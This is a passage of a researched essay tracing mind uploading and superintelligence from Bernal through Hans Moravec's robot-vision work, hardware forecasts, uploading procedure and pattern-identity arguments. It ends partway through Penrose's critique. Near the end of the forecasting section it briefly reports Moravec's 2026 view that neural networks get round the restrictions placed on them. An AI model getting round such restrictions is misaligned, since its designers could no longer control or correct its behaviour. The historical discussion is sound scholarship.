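# How mind uploading and superintelligence moved from robotics research into technology culture

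## The two ideas and their early history

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer that reproduces what the brain does. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. Both ideas already existed when the roboticist Hans Moravec argued, in the 1970s and 1980s, that computers would soon match the human brain, that machines would then improve themselves well beyond it, and that people could keep up by moving their minds into machines. Over the following decades the ideas spread, together or separately, through popular books, a Californian magazine and mailing list, research programmes and private institutes, and finally to the founders of AI companies.

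### Two separate claims

Mind uploading combines a technical proposal with a philosophical claim. The technical proposal, which researchers call whole brain emulation, is to scan a brain in detail, build a working model from the scan, and run the model on a computer so that it responds as the original brain would. This is still almost entirely theoretical. The philosophical claim is that the person would survive as the model. But even a perfect model might be only a good copy, and the person who was scanned might be dead. Advocates usually answer with pattern identity, the view that a person is the pattern of processes in the brain, not the matter that carries it.

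The Scottish neuroscientist Donald MacKay thought it absurd that a computer copy of a mind could be the original mind. According to MacKellar (2019), in *Cyborg Mind*, MacKay held that conscious experience is embodied in a living person's activity but not identical to it, so a copy would correlate with the original mind without being that mind. The philosopher Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, also questioned the assumptions behind the promise of digital immortality. It is hard to see what experiment could settle the matter, since a successful upload and a mere copy would both claim to be the original person.

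Superintelligence does not depend on uploading. A machine could outdo people at science and engineering without being a copy of a person, whether or not it was conscious. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind, and his argument does not involve brain scans. So someone can expect superintelligence and still regard uploading as impossible or as a form of suicide.

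A person could also believe in mind uploading and doubt, without contradiction, that engineers will ever design something smarter than themselves, though fewer people seem to hold this view. An emulation copies a brain that already works, so its makers would need to know how neurons behave but not how neurons add up to thought. If the copying succeeded, the resulting mind would be about as clever as the original, and possibly slower.

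The two ideas are connected in several ways, which probably explains why they have spread together. Neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, while electronic circuits switch billions of times a second, so an emulation with enough hardware might think faster than the original brain. Its owner could also copy or edit it, which would make emulation one route to superintelligence. Uploading requires surgery or scanning far beyond what human hands can do, so a very capable machine is a natural choice for the task. Anyone who expects machines to outclass people also has a reason to want to be uploaded.

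### Bernal, Clarke, Ettinger and Martin

In February 1929 the London *Daily Herald* reported on a short book by J. D. Bernal, a young Irish crystallographer, under the headline "NO MORE SEX!" *Worldly Devils*, a historian's essay on the book (McCray, 2015), also records the line "MEN WITH EARS UNDER LUNGS". A December 1929 newspaper report, *The Man of the Future*, had the calmer heading "Brain in machinery network", which is closer to what Bernal had written.

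Bernal (1929), in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, named the forces of nature, the human body, and our own desires and fears as three enemies of the rational soul. In his chapter on the body, a thought experiment he called a fable, an eminent physiologist breaks his neck and must give up either his body or his life. He chooses to live on as a brain supplied with fresh blood. Bernal noted that somebody had already performed this operation on a dog. Because a brain cut off from the world would be as good as dead, surgeons connect its nerves to electrical apparatus that can send and receive messages.

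Bernal then supposed that this might become the normal final stage of life. After sixty to a hundred and twenty years in the flesh, spent on dancing, poetry and love-making, a person would undergo a long and unpleasant transformation into a brain in a short rigid cylinder. An artificial heart, lungs and digestive system would sit outside the cylinder. The eyes would look into periscopes, telescopes and microscopes, and the limbs would resemble a crustacean's.

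All this would only postpone death, by Bernal's guess for three hundred or perhaps a thousand years. To get further, he imagined joining several brains by wire or radio into a compound mind, in which older members would pass their memories into a common stock before they died. He then came to the step that most resembles uploading. The brain would be spread out into separate groups of cells so that each part could be repaired or replaced, and even replacing a living cell with a synthetic one "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness".

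In 1929 Bernal published the idea that a brain could be replaced gradually and that the person would survive. He also described a version of what later writers call succession, the idea that machines will or should take humanity's place as its descendants. He expected the original human line to dwindle to a curious relic while a new kind of life, which "conserves none of the substance and all the spirit of the old", carried on. But he was less certain of this than the quotation suggests. He admitted his own distaste for the bodily changes, and he thought humanity might split in two, with one branch staying human and the other trying to move beyond it.

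Bernal wrote his book before the electronic computer existed, and nobody in it reads a mind out of a brain or stores it as information. The synthetic cells are simply pieces of apparatus. In a foreword dated November 1968, he counted the electronic computer among the recent triumphs of physics and mentioned its use in guidance and communications, but did not connect it to the minds in his third chapter.

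Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956) is set a billion years from now in a city whose central computer stores the inhabitants' minds as patterns of information. The computer puts them into new bodies, they live for about a thousand years, and then they return to storage. Gaydosik (2019), in a reference article on the novel, explains that the hero is unusual because the city made him from nothing, while nearly everyone else comes out of its Memory Banks. MacKellar notes that a number of commentators regard the story as one of the first about uploading, if not the first. The uploading is limited because people live and think in bodies, and the computer only stores them between lives.

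Robert Ettinger proposed freezing the dead so that they might later be revived, an idea that had nothing to do with computers. He was a physics and mathematics teacher in Michigan who had spent years in hospital with a war wound. According to the Cryonics Society, he privately published a short version of his book *The Prospect of Immortality* in 1962, and Doubleday published the full text in 1964. The blogger bheater quotes the book's opening argument in *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?* The argument starts from the established fact that a sufficiently low temperature preserves a dead body indefinitely. It then assumes that, if civilization lasts, medicine will eventually learn to repair almost any damage, including the damage done by the freezing. A frozen corpse therefore has some chance of revival, unlike a buried one.

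Most scientists did not accept the assumption. The historian Lepore writes in *The Iceman* that the consensus on thawing a frozen corpse is "you get mush", and that even perfect repair of the cells would leave, at best, a cadaver. But some physicists did read Ettinger. *Physics and life prolongation*, a 1966 article in the magazine *Physics Today*, cites his book and looks ahead to reliable methods of freezing, storing and reviving people.

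Ettinger argued for preserving people now and leaving the hard problem to the science of a later century, which he wanted to repair his own body. George Martin, a professor of pathology at the University of Washington who studied ageing, adapted this argument to uploading in 1971 in a short article in *Perspectives in Biology and Medicine*, "Brief proposal on immortality: an interim solution". Prisco (2010), in *First mind uploading proposal, 1971*, reproduces the central passage. Martin assumed that neurobiology and bioengineering would one day make it possible to read the information stored in frozen brains into computers. He expected those computers to be capable of "vastly outdoing" the activity of our own neurons, and people in this new form to contribute to culture at rates far beyond anything now imaginable.

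Prisco's title credits Martin as the first, which is fair if it means the first working scientist to make such a proposal in a journal. Martin's passage also joins the two ideas, because the people in his computers would think better than people in bodies do. But it gives very little detail, and Martin assumed the read-out without describing one.

### The AI laboratory of the 1970s

While Martin was writing, a handful of universities were trying to make computers think by other means. The researchers and students in a typical AI laboratory shared one expensive machine. Most of the American funding came from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which supported the main groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) complained that his colleagues had stopped discussing whether their computers were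 far too weak, partly because they feared this would make AI look impractical and lose it funding.

His essay, revised in 1978, lists what a decade and thousands of person-years of work had produced. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could occasionally beat champions. A chess program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open in March 1977 against strong amateurs, on a computer about twenty times as fast as any that chess programmers had used before. At MIT, a ten-year effort had produced Mathlab, which did symbolic algebra and calculus better in many ways than experienced people. Other programs could follow typed English if the grammar and vocabulary were narrow, or spoken commands drawn from about a hundred words. Vision programs could handle tasks on the level of deciding whether there was a screw on the end of a shaft.

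This ranking surprises people who find calculus hard and seeing easy. Part of the explanation is the form of the input. A chess position has at most thirty-two pieces on sixty-four squares, with exact rules for legal moves, and an algebraic formula is made of symbols. A photograph consists of unlabeled brightness values. A program has to work out which changes in brightness are edges, which edges belong together and what object they enclose before it can reason about the scene.

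The other part is the amount of arithmetic. The standard machine in AI was Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-10. It cost about half a million dollars new, and many users shared it at once. Moravec calculated that a PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds to perform one simple operation on a picture of a million points, such as subtracting from each point the average brightness around it. That operation does little more than sharpen the picture. A human eye handles about ten images a second. The difficulty multiplies for a moving robot, because it sees a new picture after every step and must understand that picture before it can safely take another step.

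People do not notice this work because, as Moravec put it, humans are "specially wired" for it. He concluded that computers were still a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the nervous system at such tasks. He thought that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and needed only machines fast enough to run them. Slow hardware explains why vision programs took so long, but it does not show that anyone knew how to write one that would have understood the scene given enough time.

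### Hans Moravec

Moravec, a Canadian computer scientist born in Austria in 1948, earned degrees from Acadia University and the University of Western Ontario. He then went to Stanford, where John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, supervised his doctorate. Stanford awarded him the degree in 1980 for his work with the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera that a large computer steered by remote control through rooms full of obstacles. That year he joined the new Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh as a research scientist. He became a research professor there in 1995 and an adjunct professor in 2005. In 2003 he helped found Seegrid, a company whose goals included a robot that could navigate on its own.

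He therefore specialized in what the AI of his day did worst, and he wrote his speculative essays alongside that work. The 1976 essay, written while he was a graduate student, already describes machines that redesign themselves and a step-by-step operation for transferring a conscious patient's mind to a computer.

### What counts as influence

That operation replaces the brain a small clump of neurons at a time, and the patient stays the same person throughout. Its likeness to Bernal's last step is obvious, but that is poor evidence that one idea came from the other. Two people who start from the same science and the same fear of death may well reach the same idea independently, as happened with freezing the dead. Biostasis' *Ev Cooper's cryonics classic published online* describes how Evan Cooper privately issued his own manuscript on physical immortality in 1962, in parallel with Ettinger's.

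A claim of influence needs firmer evidence: a citation, a statement by the person influenced, or a payment. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D*, the novelist Olaf Stapledon acknowledged Bernal's influence in the preface to *Star Maker* (1937). Lepore reports that Ettinger dated his interest in immortality to 1931, when he read "The Jameson Satellite", a science fiction story about a professor whose preserved corpse orbits the Earth until aliens revive his brain. Both statements are good evidence, though people who recall their own beginnings decades later, as in Ettinger's case, can make them neater than they were. A citation proves that an author knew of a work, but not how much it mattered to him. Money is the hardest evidence to dismiss. An investor who pays for an institute thinks its work is worth supporting, although the payment may not show which part of the work he believes.

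By this standard, nothing connects Moravec's first essay with the earlier proposals. Its long reference list covers squid, dolphins, bird brains, integrated circuits and sorting networks, but Bernal, Clarke, Ettinger, Martin and Good do not appear in it. That does not prove that he thought of everything himself, since graduate students read science fiction and few of them cite it.

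## How Moravec's robot vision work led to a forecast of human-level machines

Moravec's forecasts grew out of his work at Stanford on a robot that had to cross rooms full of obstacles. The computer that steered it was so slow that the robot spent nearly all its time standing still. Moravec worked out how much slower the computer was than the human eye, used that to estimate how much computing the whole brain does, and then estimated how long the computer industry would need to catch up.

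### The Stanford Cart

The Cart was a metal plate on bicycle wheels with a television camera on top. To steer round an obstacle, Moravec's program needed the distance to the obstacle, which a single picture does not show. The program therefore tracked objects between pictures taken before and after the Cart moved a little. A nearby chair shifts much farther between two such pictures than the far wall, which hardly moves. The program calculated each object's distance from the size of this shift, called parallax. Then the Cart moved again and the program repeated the process.

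In his 1976 essay, revised in 1978, Moravec reported that the Cart needed several minutes of computing for each frame and moved about two feet between pictures. Two later news reports describe longer steps and longer pauses. Infobae's Spanish-language *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) gives stops of up to fifteen minutes per metre, and Huxiu's Chinese-language *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) gives ten to fifteen minutes. Both retell the same 2026 interview with Moravec, about events almost fifty years earlier, so they count as one source. Their figures may differ from the essay's only because he changed the program after 1978. At a metre every ten to fifteen minutes, the Cart would take between three and five hours to cross a twenty-metre room.

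The waiting also held up the research. Moravec often could not tell whether a change to the program had helped until it had processed tens of pictures, which took hours. He could not try some of his ideas for improving it because they would have made it another ten or a hundred times slower, and a run would have taken days or weeks. One of the simpler ideas was to take pictures much closer together than two feet. This would have needed very little new programming, and he was almost certain that it would help.

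### The comparison with the eye

To measure how far his computer fell short of the human eye, Moravec needed a unit that applied to both. He chose the simple sharpening operation that took a PDP-10 at least 160 seconds. He used a million-point picture because the human optic nerve has about a million fibres.

He then estimated how many of these operations human vision performs. The visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation, so he credited it with a thousand operations per picture. At ten pictures a second, this gives 10,000 operations a second. The shortfall is that number multiplied by the PDP-10's 160 seconds:

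10,000 operations per second × 160 seconds per operation = 1,600,000

So the computer was 1.6 million times too slow. Physiologists had studied the retina and the first stages of vision in some detail, but the remainder of the 10,000 figure depends on Moravec's assumption that the cortex computes as intensively as these stages. He conceded that a clever program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, so he reduced his estimate by a factor of ten, to about 100,000 PDP-10s for human vision.

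The number of computers needed also depends heavily on how people program them. Moravec assumed handwritten machine code that ran close to the PDP-10's top speed. The same job in Lisp, the language AI researchers preferred, would have taken ten to a hundred times as many computers. An engineer who took the PDP-10s apart and rewired their components for this one task might have needed the parts of only one. Moravec's estimate of the shortfall therefore applies to general-purpose computers, which are less efficient than a circuit wired for one task but can also do other tasks.

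Moravec checked the figure by a second method that did not involve vision. He used a measure from information theory of how much a system could be computing, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it might move to next, divided by the time one move takes. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change once a millisecond, which comes to 40 trillion bits a second. For the PDP-10 he got about 8.5 million bits a second. The ratio is nearly five million, which he rounded to "about a million".

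This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula assumes that each neuron can change every millisecond, independently of its neighbours, but a brain that behaved like that would produce noise. Moravec defended it by arguing that surplus neurons use energy, so evolution would have removed them. His count of 40 billion neurons was also a guess, and elsewhere in the same essay he associated near-human intelligence with a hundred billion. Still, both methods showed that the gap was enormous, and his argument needed little more than that.

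### Computing power or ideas

Many AI researchers older than Moravec believed that the field lacked the right ideas, and that a modest computer would be enough once somebody had them. In the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, McCarthy and his co-authors blamed slow progress on programmers more than on machines. Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, quoted by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, says that McCarthy's plans for the Stanford AI project in 1963 included a fully intelligent machine within a decade. According to Huxiu, McCarthy continued to insist that a 1960s mainframe, running a million instructions a second, would be enough once his research programme was complete. Moravec said in 2026 that this disagreement was the main reason he wrote books for the public.

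Moravec began his own argument by pointing out that octopuses and squid evolved large brains and camera-like eyes separately from vertebrates, and that birds developed some of their learning abilities in brain regions that mammals do not have. He reasoned that if blind evolution had produced intelligence several times, it could not be so hard to build.

He then compared AI with the history of flight. Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft showed how hard it is to fly with too little power for the weight, but "with enough power anything will fly", he wrote. Engineers learned to refine wings by experimenting with bad aeroplanes, and he expected AI researchers to learn the same way. With fast computers, they could run competing methods against one another and improve whichever worked. The crude early programs would also do some of the work of designing better ones.

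Moravec thought AI researchers had kept quiet about how weak their computers were for fear of losing funding, and that this silence had led them to buy the wrong equipment. His remark about funding is an insider's impression, and he gave no example with it. The largest scientific computers of the day were about a hundred times as fast as a PDP-10. Physicists and chemists used them heavily, while AI laboratories used less powerful machines than they could have. Even the largest computers, though, would have been some ten thousand times too slow.

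### The ten-year forecast

Moravec expected the remaining gap to close in about ten years. The price of a transistor, allowing for gains in speed and reliability, had been falling tenfold every five years. When a cheap product reached a mass market, as the transistor radio had, the price could fall a hundredfold in that time. He thought this was about to happen with microprocessors as manufacturers put them into stoves, washing machines and cars. So he predicted that the cost of computing would fall a hundredfold over the next five years and tenfold over the following five, a thousandfold in all.

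Moravec started with a small computer that cost about $1,000 with extra memory and was somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. In 1978, a million dollars would buy a thousand of these. After a thousandfold fall in price, it would buy the equivalent of a million, the number he estimated a human-level machine would need. The computers would have to work together, so he also sketched a network through which every processor could send a message to any other about every quarter of a microsecond, and he argued that it would not have to cost more than the processors.

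This forecast failed. Moravec (1998) wrote in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that supercomputers in 1990 did a billion calculations a second. A million PDP-10s, at roughly one instruction per microsecond each, would have done a trillion. So two years after his deadline, supercomputers were still about a thousand times too slow.

The forecast was wrong partly because it overestimated how fast computers would improve. A thousandfold gain in ten years requires capacity to double every year. By Moravec's 1998 account, capacity doubled about every two years after the war and every eighteen months in the 1980s, and began doubling every year only in the late 1990s. At the eighteen-month pace, it grows about a hundredfold in a decade.

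Moravec had already made the rest of the mistake in 1978, when he added up the power of cheap processors as though somebody had already made them work together on one problem. By his reckoning, the thousand small computers that a million dollars bought that year could together run about a billion instructions a second, which is what a supercomputer ran twelve years later.

### The two later forecasts

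In *Mind Children*, Moravec used a different method to estimate the brain's computing power and allowed more time for machines to match it. He worked out how much computing the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does and scaled that up to the whole brain, which gave ten trillion operations a second. He then spent months in libraries collecting figures for how much computation a dollar had bought over the past century, from clerks with pencil and paper to silicon chips. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the trend would reach his estimate for the brain in about forty years. Ray Kurzweil later drew similar curves, which are better known to general readers.

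| Forecast | Estimate of the brain | Method | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976–78 essay | About a million PDP-10s, or roughly 1 trillion instructions a second | Image operations in the visual cortex, checked against a count of neurons | About ten years, for a million dollars |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 trillion operations a second | Computation in the retina, scaled up to the whole brain | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010, a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 |
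| Moravec, 1998 paper | 100 trillion instructions a second | Robot vision programs matched to the retina, scaled up by brain volume | Cheap machines in the 2020s |

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power grew about tenfold with each forecast. But his predicted date for human-level machines hardly changed between 1988 and 1998, because by 1998 he thought hardware was improving faster.

The forecast in *Mind Children* is about hardware, and it depended on the existing rate of improvement continuing. The book gave one date by which a wealthy laboratory could afford the computing power and a later one by which almost anyone could. Readers have often mistaken the forecast for a date for human-level AI. Some critics cite 2010 and say it failed, while newspaper headlines now treat it as a triumph, citing 2028. Moravec later made a separate forecast about what the machines would do. According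 to Elon University, he predicted in a 1995 interview with *Wired* that by 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots.

The 1998 paper gives the clearest version of the retina calculation. Moravec noted that each of the million fibres leaving the retina signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second, which is 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The human brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS.

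Multiplying by 100,000 to scale from the retina to the brain by volume is the weak step. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion. Scaling by neuron count would therefore multiply by only 1,000 and give one million MIPS, a hundredth of the volume-based figure and about the same as his estimate in the 1970s. His calculation does not establish whether volume or neuron count is the better basis for scaling.

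Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer. That is about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured the fraction Kasparov used. A tenth or a thousandth would have sounded about as plausible, and each would have implied a different estimate.

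If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a hundredfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the forecast by only about ten years. An error in the doubling rate affects the date much more, as the first forecast had shown.

The estimate is also much too low for mind uploading. One hundred million MIPS divided among 100 billion neurons gives each one a thousand instructions a second. Moravec said this was probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron, which can produce a thousand finely timed pulses in a second. His estimate assumed efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of groups of about a thousand neurons. Whole brain emulation has to simulate each neuron instead, so a computer that matched a person's abilities under his forecast might be far too weak to run a copy of that person.

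### Moravec's paradox

The work on the Cart also produced Moravec's paradox, the idea he is now best known for. It holds that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for robots, and vice versa. AI programs of the 1970s, for example, could do calculus but could barely see. Recognising a face or picking up an object, which a one-year-old does without effort, takes a machine enormous amounts of computing.

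Moravec's explanation, as Infobae summarises it, was that movement and perception became automatic over millions of years of evolution, while abstract thought is recent and therefore easier to reverse-engineer.

In 1998, Moravec put the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, but a person's ability to follow instructions step by step like a computer at less than a millionth of a MIPS. If both numbers are roughly right, a person doing sums on paper uses the brain with an efficiency of less than one part in a hundred trillion. A pocket calculator can easily outperform a person at arithmetic even though it can't recognise its owner.

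The paradox also explains why Moravec and McCarthy disagreed. Someone who thinks of intelligence as reasoning sees problems that a small computer can almost handle already. Moravec thought of intelligence mainly as perception and movement, and he had watched a robot take several minutes to process a single picture.

It is debatable how well the paradox describes today's AI. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list written partly with AI models for a journalist about to interview Moravec, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2026) points out that language models write, program and reason well while robots remain physically clumsy. The robots' clumsiness fits the paradox. But in the 1970s Moravec had also listed common sense, alongside seeing and hearing, among the things that computers did worst, and a program that can converse about almost anything has a good deal of it. People had also written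 down much of the knowledge that he thought was buried in the old parts of the brain, and a program could learn it from their text. This weakens the argument that a machine must learn to move about in the world before it can become intelligent, although moving about is still hard.

### Whether software kept pace

The three dates mean little for AI unless somebody can write the programs. Moravec claimed in 1998 that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. His evidence came mostly from thirty years of computer vision. At 1 MIPS, a program could follow a white line on a mottled background. At 10 MIPS it could track patches of grey, as guided missiles did, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road, as Carnegie Mellon's self-driving Navlab vehicles had recently shown. He expected 10,000 MIPS to be enough to find three-dimensional objects in clutter,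 because existing programs could do it in about an hour at 10 MIPS.

The last example is Moravec's best evidence, because the program already worked and only needed to run faster. But it is evidence only about tasks that somebody already knew how to program, and his list includes no task on which faster computers had failed to help. Finding objects in a bin is also far simpler than doing everything a person does.

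Moravec also noticed that more computing power changes how people write software. Good programs for reading printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached about 10 MIPS. They relied on shape detectors that programmers had built by hand, but above 100 MIPS, programs began to learn the shapes from examples. Speech recognition also shifted toward learning. In 1992 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which had learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers. Moravec concluded that learning would matter more and more. He described factory computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, which would process the training data once and pass the results on to huge numbers of machines.

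That is close to how AI companies now work, and it exposes a gap in the forecast, because his date in the 2020s is only for the cheap machine that runs the finished program. Gwern raises the same point in his list of questions, noting that Moravec mostly estimated the cost of the computing power for running a mind, while AI companies now spend enormous amounts on training to make running cheap.

Moravec also misjudged who would pay for AI. In 1998 he expected supercomputers to be powerful enough for a human-level mind within about a decade, but he thought their owners would not tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one artificial person when there were plenty of inexpensive real ones. He therefore expected AI to wait until a computer as powerful as a brain cost about $1,000. Investors have since put billions of dollars into computers for AI, because one machine's learning can be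 copied to any number of others, which spreads the cost of training over every copy. Moravec had himself noted that learning could be copied this way, but he did not connect it to the question of who would pay.

Moravec's assumption that software would keep pace with hardware held up better than his critics expected, but it depended on a method he did not believe in. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton worked down the corridor from him at Carnegie Mellon on neural networks, programs made of simple connected units that adjust their connections as they learn from data. Moravec thought they were a dead end. The idea was already available then, but it became impressive only when researchers ran it on vastly more powerful computers. This supports Moravec's emphasis on computing power much more than McCarthy's belief that the missing ingredient was an idea.

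### Moravec's own verdict

Moravec withdrew from public life a few years after publishing his second book, *Robot*, in 1999. The journalist Dan Kagan-Kans interviewed him in 2026 for a profile in *New York* magazine. Kagan-Kans was the first reporter in years to get an interview, according to *Introducing Dan Kagan-Kans*, a post in Understanding AI, the newsletter that later hired him. Moravec was 77 and spent most of his day in a reclining chair because of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. He passed the time talking to ChatGPT about nuclear power, starships and the progress of AI.

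Infobae reports that when Moravec was asked whether his 1988 prediction still stood, he said things were more or less on course and would not take much longer. He took little credit for foresight, telling Kagan-Kans that sometimes one is just lucky.

Kagan-Kans objected that Moravec had used rough estimates of computing power at various dates and a dubious figure for the brain, then projected them forward with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Computing power has grown unevenly since 1988. But Kagan-Kans thought the emphasis on computing power was brilliant and the prediction had ended up close to correct. Gwern, a sympathetic judge, calls the hardware forecast "remarkably accurate", although Huxiu reports that he once thought the idea seemed like numerology before changing his mind.

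The way the machines work surprised Moravec. He asked who would have thought that Hinton's silly ideas could, practically overnight, pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Neural networks had looked to him like a cargo cult, an imitation of something the builders did not understand, and he compared them to a bamboo control tower. Kagan-Kans noticed that others had once made the same objection to Moravec, who also proposed to match the brain without knowing how it worked.

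Moravec had expected engineers to build advanced AI with hand-designed modules, some to provide particular skills and others to allow or forbid particular behaviour. He had been calm about machines replacing people partly because he believed their designers would decide what the machines wanted. In 2026 he said he did not think such control would work very well, pointing to the way neural networks get round restrictions.

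## Moravec's procedure for moving a mind into a computer

Near the end of his 1978 essay, Moravec considered how a person might keep up with machines that continually improved themselves. He argued that genetic engineering would not be enough, because a redesigned human would still be made of protein, which works only in a narrow range of temperatures and tolerates little radiation. For "the egomaniacs among us" he proposed an operation that would move a person's mind from the brain into a computer while the person stayed awake.

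### The operation in the 1978 essay

The patient lies in an operating theatre next to a computer that is powerful enough to match a human brain but has no program to run. The surgeon, which Moravec thought would probably be a machine, numbs the skull but not the brain, so the patient stays fully conscious. Moravec then describes a cycle:

1. The surgeon opens the skull and chooses a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface. Its instruments record the clump's structure and chemistry without damaging it.
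2. The surgeon writes a program that behaves as the whole clump does and starts it on a small part of the computer.
3. Very fine wires bring the program the same signals that the clump receives from its neighbours. The patient and the surgeon both check that the program responds correctly.
4. The surgeon puts tiny relays, which are electrically controlled switches, between the clump and the rest of the brain. At first they pass on the clump's own signals. On command they pass on the program's signals instead.
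5. The patient presses a button that works the relays, releases it and presses it again. There should be no difference.
6. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection to the program permanent and removes the clump.

The surgeon moves on to the next clump, sometimes combining several small programs into a more efficient one. When no neurons remain, the computer does all the thinking, and the patient has not lost consciousness or even a train of thought. Finally, the surgeon replaces the old senses and muscles with better artificial ones. Moravec considered this no different from fitting an artificial leg or a pacemaker.

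The schedule is not realistic. At 100 neurons to a clump, the 40 billion neurons that Moravec assumed make 400 million clumps, which would take almost thirteen years at one clump a second. Each clump would also need a huge number of relays, because a neuron in the cortex typically connects to thousands of others. Moravec offered the procedure only as an example of how someone might move a mind into a computer.

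### The version in *Mind Children*

Most readers learned of the procedure from *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) replaced the clumps with thin layers. A robot surgeon rests a hand packed with microscopic machinery on the exposed brain. Magnetic resonance maps the chemistry of the first few millimetres, while antennas pick up the pulses passing among the neurons. The surgeon then writes a program for the top layer. A screen shows any mismatch between the program's signals and the real ones, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they agree almost perfectly.

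The relays are gone too. When the patient presses the button, electrodes in the hand override the nearby neurons and inject the program's output wherever the layer would have sent its own. The layer still receives signals and reacts to them, but its reactions have no effect. Microscopic tools cut it away, suction removes the cells, and the hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre to the next layer. If the layers were half a millimetre thick, a few hundred repetitions would reach the bottom of the brain.

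The procedure also ends more violently in the book. When the surgeon lifts its hand out of the empty skull, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. The patient experiences a moment of quiet and darkness, then opens the eyes of a new robot body.

### Life as a program

In both versions the computer has a speed control. It stays on "slow" during the operation so that the program keeps time with the remaining neurons, and afterwards the patient turns it up and thinks a thousand times faster. At that speed a month feels like more than eighty years. Moravec imagined that, while an object was falling, someone could research whether to catch it. He thought such a person would soon get bored and want to edit the program to delay boredom.

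Moravec inferred several other abilities from the fact that a program can be read out and stored. Loading it into a second machine would create a second thinking version of the patient. A copy on magnetic tape would be a backup that could be restarted after a fatal accident, with only the latest memories missing. The patient could also travel to the Moon by radio. A computer there would run the program and radio the new memories back to the original, which had stayed switched off. If the original stayed on, there would be two versions with different memories of the trip.

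Those memories could then be merged, each labelled with the body in which it happened, much as ordinary memories carry a rough date. Moravec saw no reason to limit merging to copies of one person, so people could also trade memories and skills with one another. Nobody could store everything that civilisation knew, and somebody else's skill would often be better than one's own. He therefore expected people to replace more and more of themselves, until they lost their individuality and became part of a shared mind that might also include dolphins, elephants and whales.

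Backups and radio travel benefit the patient only if a program running somewhere else is still the same person. In 1978 Moravec stated that a person is essentially a packet of information, but he did not defend the claim until the 1980s.

### The argument for pattern identity

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) distinguished two views of what a person is. He used the term body identity for the view that a person is a particular body, and that only continuity of its material can preserve the person. He contrasted this with pattern identity, the view that the person continues if the process going on in the head and body continues, and "the rest is mere jelly."

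Moravec illustrated the difference between body identity and pattern identity with a matter transmitter, a science-fiction device that takes a traveller apart atom by atom, sends a description to a receiver and builds a duplicate there from local atoms. If body identity is right, the machine kills the traveller, but if pattern identity is right, the traveller survives the trip. Moravec compared the traveller to a written message. "I am not jelly" is still one message after it has gone from his brain through a keyboard into thousands of printed books.

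The comparison explains pattern identity but gives a doubter little reason to accept it, since whether a person is like a message is the question in dispute. The surgery provides a better argument, although Moravec never set it out formally. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A program can do everything that a small clump of neurons does for the rest of the brain.
2. If the rest of the brain gets the same signals as before, the patient's conscious mind stays the same.
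3. The patient therefore survives the replacement of one clump.
4. A series of replacements, each of which the patient survives, is also something the patient survives.
5. So the mind in the computer at the end is the patient.
6. None of the original brain remains, so the patient must have been the pattern and not the matter.

Moravec then reasoned that if a person is a pattern, it does not matter how the pattern reached the computer, and a faithful copy made all at once is as good as the original.

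Moravec's gradual method is more persuasive than George Martin's 1971 proposal to copy a dead brain. In Martin's version the patient dies, and years later a machine starts up with his memories. The obvious description is that one person has died and another has a good imitation of his mind. Moravec's patient stays alive and awake throughout, and there is nobody else to whom the thoughts could belong. The steps also resemble things that people already survive, since brains lose neurons all the time and surgeons fit artificial parts. A sceptic has to say which clump's replacement killed the patient, and every answer sounds arbitrary.

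### Whether the program would be conscious

In February 1990 the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose reviewed *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books. He found the surgery horrific, and his main complaint was that the book did not separate established science from wild speculation. He also objected that Moravec had presented the idea that thinking is computation as settled, without telling readers that anybody disagreed. Penrose's own view was that conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computer can calculate. He described another alternative, which he credited to the Berkeley philosopher John Searle, that a computer could in principle simulate a brain perfectly and still feel nothing.

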